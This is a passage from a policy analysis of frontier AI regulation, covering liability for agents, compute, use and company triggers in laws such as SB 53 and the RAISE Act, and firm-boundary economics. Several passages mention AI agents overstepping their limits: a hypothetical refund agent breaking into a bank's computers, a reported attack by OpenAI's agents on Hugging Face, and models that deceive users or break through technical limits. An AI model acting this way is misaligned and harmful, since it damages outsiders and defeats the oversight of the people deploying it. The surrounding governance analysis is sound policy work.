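Cloud suppliers meet the first two conditions, because terrorists and foreign hackers are hard to punish and a supplier earns money from every customer it accepts. Whether they meet the other two depends on the activity. Few suppliers have enough chips to train a frontier model, and the electricity use and bills make the work obvious. A duty on cloud suppliers to verify who is behind very large training runs therefore looks practical, although it would miss developers that own their data centres. But a person running a small downloaded model could switch to another supplier or use a computer at home, and a supplier could recognise misuse only by reading its customers' work.

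A supplier that faces heavy liability may cut off customers on weak evidence. Disconnecting one developer disables every product that depends on it, so a duty to report suspicious activity to a regulator seems safer than a duty to disconnect.

Governments may also regulate cloud suppliers because many companies rely on the same few. Reed and colleagues, whose project received funding from Microsoft, expected Britain to designate major AI providers as critical third parties to the financial system by the end of 2026. Designation imposes governance duties meant to keep services running, but it does not make a supplier responsible for what its customers do with a model.

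### Agents that choose their own methods

Duties usually fall on people who can foresee a risk and control it. AI agents make both harder. A user sets the goal, but the agent chooses the steps, and it can use outside tools or enlist other agents. An airline might tell an agent to reduce refund fraud and later discover that it had broken into a bank's computers to check passengers' accounts.

Some deployers have tried to shift responsibility to the AI system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Reed and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which the Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly flagged thousands of minority benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The data protection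 regulator replied that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its results is responsible for them.

These decisions give deployers a clear reason to be careful, and California's AB 316 rules out a similar defence in civil lawsuits. But responsibility for outcomes is often weaker in practice than it sounds. Reed and colleagues note that regulators tend to be lenient towards organisations that followed official guidance, and that no oversight system can prevent every failure. The responsibility then becomes something like a duty to take thorough precautions, though neither companies nor regulators yet know which precautions work on agents.

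Liability based on what a company knew can also discourage it from finding out. A deployer that records everything its agents do creates evidence against itself, while one that records little can plead ignorance. A separate duty to keep logs, with its own penalty, would remove the advantage of keeping few records.

The deployer can still limit the damage without predicting an agent's behaviour. The airline in the example could have given its agent access only to the airline's booking system. Reed and colleagues favour technical limits of this kind over reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards. An ordinary deployer cannot discover whether a model tends to break through such limits, because that takes extensive testing and the power to retrain the model. The developer should therefore have to test for this tendency, tell deployers the results and correct the tendency if it finds one.

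OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so there was nobody else to share the duty. Responsibility is harder to assign when many companies' agents share a weakness. If hundreds of banks use agents built on similar models, the agents may all sell the same assets at the same moment, even if every bank has kept its own agent within sensible limits. No bank could predict this from its own records. A developer could test how large numbers of copies of its model behave together, and a financial regulator could run the same test across models from different developers.

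## Should the law apply by model, by use or by company?

A legislature that puts duties on developers must decide which developers to cover. It could cover anyone who trains a large model, anyone whose system makes a certain kind of decision, or any company above a certain size. The test for whether a law applies is called its trigger. A trigger set too low burdens laboratories and start-ups that pose little danger, while one set too high exempts companies that may pose a great deal.

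### Three kinds of trigger

A model trigger depends on a property of the AI model, usually its training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. The 10^26 figure is a total, though some accounts wrongly give it as a rate per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days.

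A use trigger depends on what somebody does with AI. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have covered systems whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to a job or to services such as banking, insurance, healthcare and education. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments.

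A company trigger depends on who the developer is. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think laws on frontier AI should mainly cover large developers, though they would keep some model and use rules. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration.

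Dean Ball's job at OpenAI is relevant to weighing this argument, though he made it a year before he joined the company. He became OpenAI's Head of Strategic Futures in July 2026 (Foundation for American Innovation, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, 2026), and his work there includes shaping its frontier AI policy (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). A $1 billion trigger would almost certainly cover OpenAI, so the proposal doesn't exempt his employer. But it would spare OpenAI's business customers the paperwork of a use rule, which any developer would welcome.

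### What training compute leaves out

Training compute was a reasonable proxy for capability when the models that used the most of it were usually the most capable. OpenAI weakened that link in September 2024 with o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Such models perform better with more computing power while they answer (inference compute), which a training threshold doesn't count. Reasoning models can also be small. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics yet would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. Hundreds of small models working together as agents might also be more dangerous than one large model, but a threshold would apply to each one separately.

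Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing that generates artificial training data, repeats a failed training run or lets a released model go on learning. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, but it doesn't mention artificial data or failed runs. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate its training data, the model would exceed the law's threshold only if the operations used to generate data counted.

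A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies as computing becomes cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $150 million today and the price halved every two years, they would cost less than $20 million in six years. The law would then cover many companies far behind the frontier. SB 1047 would have prevented this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, but that would have exempted cheaper models even if they were as dangerous as the ones that first worried legislators. A cost test therefore suits new dangers that appear first at the leading companies, while a fixed compute threshold is better for known dangers that remain as the technology gets cheaper.

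A legislature could instead apply the law directly to models with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts disagree about how to measure these abilities, and that a developer could avoid being covered by not looking for them.

Compute does have practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider's bills give outsiders some way to check it. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Research spending is hard for outsiders to verify, because a private company usually doesn't have to publish it.

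### Risks that belong to the company

Some dangers do not come from a single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the risk would depend partly on the staff and other software involved. A law that regulated only models would miss much of this.

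Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. A drug doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. AI developers are more like banks, because they keep changing their models and safeguards after release.

The Hugging Face intrusion supports their view. No customer was using the agents, so a use trigger like the one in HB 1709 would not have applied. A rule that took effect only on release would have missed the unreleased research model, whereas a company trigger would have covered the testing. But a law can cover a company without imposing duties that fit the danger. SB 53 applies to developers like OpenAI, yet its reporting duty did not cover the intrusion.

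Applying the law by company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a public report with each "new frontier model" or "substantially modified" version, and lets large developers explain in their own frameworks how they judge whether a change is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could report regularly on dangerous abilities found in any of their systems, and report major decisions in between. Developers then could not avoid a report by calling a new model an update.

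But research spending is open to interpretation too. Suppose a developer buys $2 billion of chips that will last four years and spends $400 million on staff and electricity. If the law counts the whole purchase, the developer has spent $2.4 billion that year. If the law counts only a quarter of the chips' price, the total is $900 million, which falls below a $1 billion threshold. Accountants have long handled such questions, so this problem is probably easier than defining compute for training methods that nobody has invented yet.

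### What use rules are good for

HB 1709 shows how broadly a use rule can apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it treated any choice with a material effect on the outcome as a decision. A company might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, or to draft the job description with a chatbot. Companies would also have had to answer technical questions about AI systems that even experts find hard. Some would have given up on AI, and others would have let only senior managers decide how to use it, leaving less room for staff to experiment. Use rules also protect poorly against a model that has learned in training to deceive people, since users usually cannot detect this and may themselves be deceived.

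These are good objections to HB 1709, but a legislature could write a narrower rule covering only final decisions on loans, jobs and insurance. Use rules are also the best way to deal with some harms. Whether a bank discriminates against borrowers depends on its data and lending criteria, which the developer usually cannot see. A simple scoring program that cost $10,000 can treat applicants as unfairly as a frontier model, and no compute or spending threshold would cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave such narrow systems out of their proposal and accept that some use rules are justified.

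In his veto message on SB 1047, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, an objection that also applies to company triggers.

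### Small firms, imitators and open weights

A law that applies by company can miss a new firm. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Suppose several leading researchers start a company, raise $5 billion and train a powerful model within a year. With no revenue from the previous year, the company would avoid those duties however dangerous its model was. A $1 billion spending trigger that counts planned spending would cover it. Spending is a better test than revenue for rich newcomers, but neither covers a firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

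One cheap method is distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it, covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The distillation clause would have closed part of the gap that o1-mini exposed by covering small models from large developers. But a company that cheaply distilled another developer's model would not have become a large developer by doing so. New York removed the clause when it amended the act in 2026.

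Open weights create a similar gap. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power a person has used or intends to use, so it probably doesn't cover someone who uses little computing power to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

These gaps matter more when open-weight models trail the frontier by less time. Suppose the leading developers' models gain a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model gains it in October. If the developers report the ability promptly, the government has nine months to prepare, for example by helping hospitals fix vulnerable software. From October, anyone can download a model with that ability, so rules for the leading developers no longer restrict access to it. If the lag were only two months, the warning would be much less useful.

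The lag matters a great deal for hacking because once an open-weight model can do what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, a criminal who downloads it won't have to get past a developer's filters. An open-weight model might trail by a few months on written tests and by much longer on a complicated attack, so governments should measure the lag on the dangerous task itself.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large developers may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They worry that strict controls on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and fail without international cooperation. They favour spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. California's legislature knowingly left the same gap in SB 53, writing in the bill's findings that models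 from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

Combining triggers could narrow the gap. A modest compute threshold could determine who must test a model before publishing its weights, and the test results could determine whether stricter duties apply. This would remove the incentive to avoid testing, at least above the threshold, but it would still miss people who cheaply modify a model that is already public.

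### Splitting the company

A developer that spends $1.5 billion a year on research could divide the work among three companies that spend $500 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording refers to a single "individual or entity", so, read literally, it would cover none of the three. They reply that the law already treats connected companies as one in areas such as banking and employment. They also expect a sham split to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

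The state laws deal with this problem in their definitions. All three add together the revenue of affiliates, which are companies under common control. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also treat a group acting in concert as one person. New York requires a privately held large developer to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which would help officials see who is behind a new company.

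These rules work less well for partial ownership. A start-up might depend on money and chips from a technology company that owns 30% of its shares. If that stake doesn't amount to control, the investor's revenue doesn't count, and the start-up may face only the lighter duties. Companies make these deals for many reasons besides avoiding regulation, so officials could not treat them all as evasion.

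### How current laws combine triggers

The three American states use a model trigger to decide whether a developer is covered and a company trigger to decide how much it must do. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information when it releases the model and report serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also write a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law of this kind, with a model trigger but duties that cover the whole company, could be a sensible step towards a full company trigger.

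| Law | Model trigger | Company trigger | Use trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, for heavier duties | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same | Same | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same | Same | None |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation on other grounds | None for systemic risk | Separate list of high-risk uses |

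These similarities partly result from bargaining. SB 53's revenue threshold was originally $100 million, and an earlier draft let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators raised the threshold and let the Department of Technology only recommend changes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York first defined large developers by their spending on computing, then adopted California's revenue test. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

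Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers operate across the country. Illinois will not require safety frameworks until January 2028, a year after its law takes effect. Ziosi and colleagues still list which companies to cover as one of the choices California faces in carrying out SB 53. Ball was in the advisory group for their report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, has since moved to Anthropic.

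The EU's systemic-risk category starts at a compute threshold ten times lower than the one in American state laws. Regulators can also consider a model's size, training data, cost, energy use, test results and reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model below the threshold. The EU could therefore cover a small reasoning model that the state laws would miss. But a developer below the threshold cannot be sure in advance whether the heavier duties will apply.

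### One firm and one model

An invented company, Larch, shows how much it matters whether the law applies by model, by use or by company. Larch spends $300 million a year on AI research and has $200 million in revenue. It trains a model using 4 × 10^25 operations for $60 million, and the model turns out to be very good at hacking. Larch sells it in America and Europe. One customer, a bank, uses it to decide on loans.

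The next year, Larch trains the same model further, which raises the total to 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the cost to $165 million. A retailer with $2 billion in revenue and no AI research of its own then buys Larch. The table applies each test to these three stages. The tests include proposals that never became law and New York's original test, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes.

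| Test | First version | After further training | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| HB 1709 (not enacted) | Covered for lending | Covered for lending | Covered for lending |
| $1 billion research spending (proposed) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Not covered | Full duties | Full duties |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Not covered | Lighter duties | Full duties |
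| EU systemic-risk category | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The only American test that covers Larch's first version is the one for lending, which would do nothing about hacking. Larch could publish the model's weights without owing any duty under the three state laws. Its duties become much heavier after the later purchase, although the model and the people who run it stay the same. Revenue shows reasonably well whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the company's work is.

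The EU's lower threshold covers Larch from the start, but it would also cover a model of the same size with no hacking ability, unless the developer persuaded regulators to exempt it. California could reduce its gap in coverage without lowering its threshold for every model. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, may include tests based on a model's abilities. Such a test could bring Larch's first version within SB 53 if someone had measured its hacking ability, which the law does not currently require for a model of that size.

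## What do economic theories of the firm say about whom to regulate?

When a law applies by company, its coverage depends on where one company ends and another begins. Companies set those boundaries when they decide what to make in-house, what to buy and which activities to put in a separate business, and they can change them after a law passes. Economists call the study of these choices the theory of the firm.

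Larch, the hypothetical developer whose model is very good at hacking, faces such a choice. It could sell access to the model to Alder, a hypothetical security company that would build an agent to search hospitals' computers for weaknesses. Or Larch could build the agent itself and sell it to hospitals. In either case, the agent might stray outside a hospital's network and damage someone else's computers.

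### The cost of using a market

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist because using a market costs money. Buyers have to discover prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is especially useful when a buyer needs a service for a long time and can't predict exactly what he will want. So although prices can in principle direct all production, inside a firm they mostly don't. A worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager tells him to, not because the other department pays more.

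Suppose Alder could build the hospital agent for $10 million a year, while Larch, which knows little about hospitals, would need $12 million a year to build it. If negotiating with Alder and checking its work costs $1 million, Larch does better to sell access. If it costs $3 million, Larch does better to build the agent itself.

Coase also noticed that governments often treat a sale between two firms differently from the same transaction inside one firm. A sales tax, for example, falls only on the sale, so it encourages firms to produce more in-house. Coase doubted that such laws explained why firms exist, but he thought they made existing firms larger.

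An AI law could have the same effect. Suppose a rule required paperwork costing $2 million a year from developers that sell model access, but nothing from those that use their own models. Selling access through Alder would now cost $13 million instead of $11 million, so Larch would build the agent itself for $12 million, despite knowing less about hospitals than Alder. The regulator would receive no paperwork. A duty to test the model should therefore apply whether Larch sells access or builds the product. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers' frameworks to cover their internal use of models.

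### When companies depend on each other

Oliver Williamson, an American economist, developed Coase's idea in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He assumed that people cannot foresee everything and that some will exploit whatever a contract leaves out. The risk of such exploitation depends mainly on asset specificity, or how much of an investment's value would be lost if the parties stopped dealing with each other.

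Suppose Alder spends $8 million adapting its agent to Larch's model, and $6 million of that would be wasted if Alder switched to another model. After that, Larch could raise its charges by almost $6 million before Alder would gain by switching. Economists call this hold-up. Alder can foresee this, so it may refuse to invest without a long-term contract or a merger.

Uncertainty makes hold-up harder to prevent, because no contract can list everything that might happen when Larch changes its model. Frequency matters too, because a joint committee or standing arbitrator costs money to set up and is worthwhile only if the companies deal with each other often. Williamson therefore expected companies to use ordinary market contracts for standard goods, and to merge or build a lasting relationship where investments are specific and dealings are frequent and uncertain. Paul Joskow's 1987 study of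 coal contracts supports part of this account, since power companies that depended more on a particular supplier signed longer contracts.

The relationship between a regulator and a frontier developer has similar features. An official might spend a year learning how Larch monitors its agents, and much of that knowledge would be useless at another company. Larch and the official will meet again over each new model, and neither knows what the next one will be able to do. Victor Goldberg argued in *Regulation and Administered Contracts* (1976) that utility regulation resembles a long-term contract between a company and its customers, with the regulator acting for the customers.

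A law written on this pattern would set broad duties, give officials continuous access to information, and state how the duties can change and who settles disputes. The frontier AI laws contain only some of these parts. SB 53, for example, requires the developers it covers to review their frameworks every year but gives the state no role in deciding the changes.

Long relationships also expose the government to hold-up. In *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976), Williamson described how Oakland, California, awarded a cable television franchise to the company that offered the best terms. The company fell behind schedule and the work cost more than expected, but the city accepted weaker terms instead of starting again with another company. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if its only expert on Larch's systems had spent years with Larch's staff. Rotating inspectors would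 reduce this dependence, but each new inspector would have to learn the systems from scratch.

Fixed rules suit requirements that officials can specify now, such as a 48-hour deadline for reporting stolen model weights. Williamson's argument supports a more flexible relationship between the regulator and a developer only where the regulator needs knowledge specific to that developer and expects its own requirements to change.

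### Who decides what the contract leaves open

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) and *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) explain the boundaries of firms through residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Whoever owns an asset holds these rights over it.

Suppose Larch's contract with Alder sets the price and hours of service but doesn't cover what happens if the model starts attacking the wrong networks. Larch holds the weights, so Larch decides whether to withdraw the model, and Alder can only request a withdrawal.

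Ownership also affects who invests. Suppose Alder could spend $4 million on improvements worth $6 million, and Larch could spend $5 million on improvements worth $8 million. Neither can prove to a court how much work it did, so they can't write the work into their contract. The company that owns the weights can use its improvements without the other's help, so it keeps their full value. The other company has to bargain afterwards and receives half the value of its improvements.

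| Who owns the weights | Larch's return on $5 million | Alder's return on $4 million | Who invests | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | $8 million | $3 million | Larch | $3 million |
| Alder | $4 million | $6 million | Alder | $2 million |

Larch should own the weights here, because its investment matters more. But neither arrangement encourages both companies to invest, which is one reason separate firms may do too little safety work even when they bargain sensibly.

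Laws, like contracts, leave gaps. If a danger arises that neither covers, the company that controls the model will decide what to do about it. This is a reason to place legal duties on the companies that control a model's weights, updates and shutdown, whatever they call themselves.

| Arrangement | Who can update the model | Who can shut it down | Duties that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder buys access through Larch's servers | Larch | Larch for all customers; Alder for its own agent | Larch corrects or withdraws the model; Alder limits what the agent can reach |
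| Alder runs a licensed copy | Alder, for its copy | Alder, for its copy | Larch tests before delivery and reports later discoveries; Alder monitors the agent and can stop it |
| Larch publishes the weights | Anyone, for their own copy | Nobody, for all copies | Larch tests before publication; each operator answers for its own copy |
| Larch builds and runs the agent | Larch | Larch | Larch has all these duties |

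In the paper that proposes private certification, Ball lists safety tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility. They include checking training data for security flaws, making models resist manipulation and giving the government models to test before release. A developer that publishes its weights cannot guarantee some of these protections, because others can remove them.

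Control is an imperfect guide to whom to regulate if companies can give it up to avoid a duty. Larch might license a copy of its agent to Alder so that Alder becomes responsible for shutting it down. To address this, the law could require a licensor to check, before delivering the weights, that the licensee can monitor and stop the agent.

### Harm inside and outside the company

A single company bears costs that two separate companies might shift to each other. Suppose an update to Larch's model could disable the limits on Alder's agent, causing damage that Alder would spend $3 million to repair, and Larch could prevent this with a $1 million test. If Alder pays for the repairs and the contract doesn't mention updates, Larch has no direct reason to run the test. A company that owned both the model and the agent would run the test.

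The same reasoning applies to the example from Laufer and colleagues, in which a developer and a deployer split the revenue equally. A merged company would receive all the revenue, so it would add 0.5 units of safety at each stage. Total safety would rise from 0.5 to 1 without regulation, the same level as under the best pair of legal minimums.

Regulators might therefore need fewer rules about what a developer owes its own product team than about what it owes an outside deployer. But merging Larch with Alder wouldn't make either of them pay for damage to a stranger's computers. OpenAI filled every role itself in the Hugging Face attack, and that did not protect the outsider. Mergers also reduce competition, so a possible safety gain is a weak reason for governments to encourage them.

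### Rewarding what the regulator can measure

Regulators can observe some safety work much more easily than the rest. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) examines a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If putting more effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into another, a strong reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. For example, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

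Suppose Larch's safety team has 50 weeks before a release. It can divide them between a bioweapons test that the regulator will check and a search for dangerous behaviour that no test covers yet. Each kind of work is worth $1 million times the square root of the weeks spent on it, so the early weeks are the most valuable. An equal split makes each kind worth $5 million, for a total of $10 million.

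Now suppose the regulator imposes a very large fine for failing the bioweapons test, and the team spends 49 weeks on it. That work is worth $7 million and the rest of its work only $1 million. The measured result improves, but the total value falls to $8 million.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that weak incentives can be best when important work is hard to measure. They also suggested giving the measurable tasks to one person, under strong incentives, and the rest to another. A regulator could apply this by requiring developers to keep a separate team for open-ended investigation, with its own budget. It could also change some tests without notice.

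The conclusion depends on the team's time being limited. If Larch hired more testers because of the fine, it could improve the measured work without reducing the rest. The two kinds of work may also help each other, since engineers preparing for a known test can discover an unknown problem. Weak incentives are useful only if the developer would do the unmeasured work anyway. A company with no commercial reason to look for unknown dangers might spend the whole 50 weeks making its product faster.

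Holmström and Milgrom used the same reasoning to explain why firms employ some workers and contract with others. An independent contractor keeps the profit from its work, which gives it a strong incentive to do whatever its customer measures. A salaried employee has a weaker incentive but may neglect less of the work that isn't measured. They cited research on electronics companies, which tended to employ their own salespeople when individual performance was hard to measure. Similarly, when a government contracts out its inspections, the contractor may neglect the parts that are hard to measure.

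### When companies split to escape liability

These theories all explain which arrangement is best for the companies that choose it. In Coase's theory, a firm reduces its own costs, and in Williamson's, companies protect themselves from each other. None includes harm to outsiders unless the law makes somebody pay for it, so an arrangement can be efficient for those companies and bad for everyone else. Companies' responses to liability are the clearest example.

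In 1973 Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone and hired Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned by two former Allied employees, to make it instead. Allied was to supply the raw materials and buy the finished pesticide. Kepone dust soon covered the floor of the plant, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the firm never paid because by then it was worth only $32 (Alberini and Austin 1999, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*).

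Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy. They studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which cause disease long after exposure. Large damages give companies a reason to avoid liability, and the delay gives them time to do so. Ringleb and Wiggins analysed the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980 and attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to the wish to avoid liability. In a related book chapter, they linked the change to new liability rules in the early 1970s.

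The 20% figure doesn't prove that large companies were moving their dangerous work into separate firms. Hansmann and Kraakman point out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that the study does not report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries rather than independent. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, shows that small firms can multiply even if every company can pay in full for the harm it causes. If harm grows faster than output, higher liability makes large-scale production more expensive, so existing firms shrink and leave room for new ones.

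Oil shipping provides more direct evidence of motive. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills in American waters. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine then announced that they would carry less oil to the United States in their own ships. One Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil until it arrived, and so bear the risk of a spill, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Companies that owned only one ship held 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the Act, so other causes probably contributed to the increase.

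Liability can still improve safety on balance. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin compared the severity of toxic spills across American states from 1987 to 1995, as the number with strict liability for pollution cleanup rose from 27 to 40. They found that strict liability made spills less severe, but the effect appeared only after they accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. They also found signs that large firms were passing risky work to smaller ones. Another abstract of the paper adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. Shifting risky work to smaller firms therefore seems to have weakened the deterrent without cancelling the benefit.

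### Subsidiaries, contractors and spin-outs

Suppose Larch has $500 million in assets and builds the hospital agent itself. Each year the agent has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage to strangers. A $2 million safeguard would halve the risk. If Larch runs the agent, the safeguard saves it $2.5 million a year in expected damages, so Larch buys it. If a subsidiary with $10 million in assets runs the agent, the safeguard saves the subsidiary only $50,000 a year, because it can't lose more than its assets. The subsidiary doesn't buy the safeguard, so moving the agent there could make it more dangerous.

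| Route | Example from another industry | What an injured stranger can normally reach | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch creates a subsidiary | Companies that own a single tanker | The subsidiary's assets | Parent pays what the subsidiary cannot |
| Larch hires a contractor | Allied Chemical and Life Sciences Products | The contractor's assets, unless Larch was also at fault | Larch shares liability, or must hire a firm that can pay |
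| Larch's researchers leave and start a company | Small firms entering hazardous industries | The new company's assets | Minimum assets or insurance for anyone running such an agent |

AI makes some of these routes cheaper than they were for oil companies. A shipper that put a tanker in a separate company could still lose a valuable ship, so some shippers moved their oil to small ferry vessels before entering American waters. Larch could give its subsidiary a copy of the model and keep the original, so it would lose very little if the subsidiary went bankrupt.

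But Larch couldn't escape every claim this way. It trained the model, so a stranger could still sue it for careless training or for ignoring a known flaw. A subsidiary protects Larch best when the harm comes from how somebody ran the agent, such as giving it access to the wrong network.

Shareholders can also escape liability if harm occurs long after their company closes. Hansmann and Kraakman report that state laws commonly keep shareholders liable for a dissolved company's debts for three to five years. A small developer could publish a dangerous model, pay out its cash to shareholders and close, and a criminal might first use the model six years later.

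### Making the parent company pay

Because the state frontier laws count affiliates' revenue together, Larch could not avoid the heavier duties by dividing its revenue among subsidiaries. But that rule does not make a parent company pay damages that a subsidiary owes.

Under ordinary company law, a parent company is not liable just because it owns a subsidiary. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about polluted land, but held that a parent is directly liable if it managed the polluting operations itself. Courts can also disregard the separation between companies, but they usually do so only when the owner has abused it. A parent that kept the power to update or shut down its subsidiary's AI agent might be directly liable on similar reasoning, although *Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute and would not settle an AI case.

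Hansmann and Kraakman propose a broader change, in which shareholders would pay the damages that their company could not, each in proportion to their holding. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets causes $500 million of damage, and a technology company owns 30% of its shares. The technology company would owe 30% of the unpaid $450 million, or $135 million. Unlike the revenue rules in the state laws, their rule would make investors liable even if they do not control the developer.

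Supporters of limited liability reply that it helps companies raise capital, which matters to developers that need billions of dollars. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that the evidence does not settle the question, but they think supporters of the present rule should have to justify it. They would keep limited liability against claims by lenders and others who deal with a company by contract, because lenders can charge more for the risk, while a hospital whose computers an AI agent damages had no chance to do so. The proposal seems easiest to defend for parent companies, which usually have other businesses to absorb a loss, and is harder to apply to thousands of small shareholders.

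Parent liability doesn't cover a contractor or spin-out that Larch doesn't own. Van ’t Veld and colleagues list other options, including liability for companies that deal with a firm too poor to pay, licences that require proof of funds, and stricter bankruptcy law. A command rule is also harder to escape, because it can bind whoever runs a dangerous agent, even a small firm. Inside a corporate group, the duties should cover all the work, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend for a single developer, so that they still apply if the safety team or the testing computers move to a subsidiary.

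### Will AI agents redraw company boundaries?

Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue in *The Headless Firm* that if firms exist because markets are costly to use, AI agents that search, negotiate and check work cheaply should make firms smaller. Connecting 20 software components directly to one another can require 190 links, but only 20 if every component uses a shared standard. They predict that large companies in fast-changing fields will be replaced by many specialised agents, coordinated through common standards.

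The prediction holds if checking the results of a task that involves four agents costs, say, twice as much as checking a task that involves one, but fails if it costs at least four times as much. The cost might rise that much if somebody had to work out which agent caused each mistake. Klein and Wieczorek accept that work could return to large companies if liability became concentrated in one place. They also note that AI may make large firms less expensive to manage, and that the companies supplying the underlying models may themselves become dominant. Both founded a business in this field, and they offer testable predictions but no data.

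In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) doubt that responsibility will move as easily as the work. A hospital's general-purpose agent might use Larch's tool to list weaknesses in the hospital's network. If staff can check the list with little effort and responsibility can pass to the supplier, the tool becomes an interchangeable component. But somebody has to review and answer for a decision to disconnect intensive-care monitors for repair. Hydari and Muzaffar expect work like this to stay inside an organisation that can keep evidence and sign off the result.

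Their argument is useful to a regulator because law partly determines whether responsibility can be transferred. If a contract could move all liability to a tiny supplier, more of the dangerous work would move there too. They also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when employees put company policy into instructions for an agent. A hospital manager might tell the agent to ignore old machines, and nobody would record who made that rule or test its effects. If companies had to keep such instructions, investigators could find them. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their theory with cases such as auditing and legal work but do not test it, so it is too early to base a regulatory trigger on either paper.

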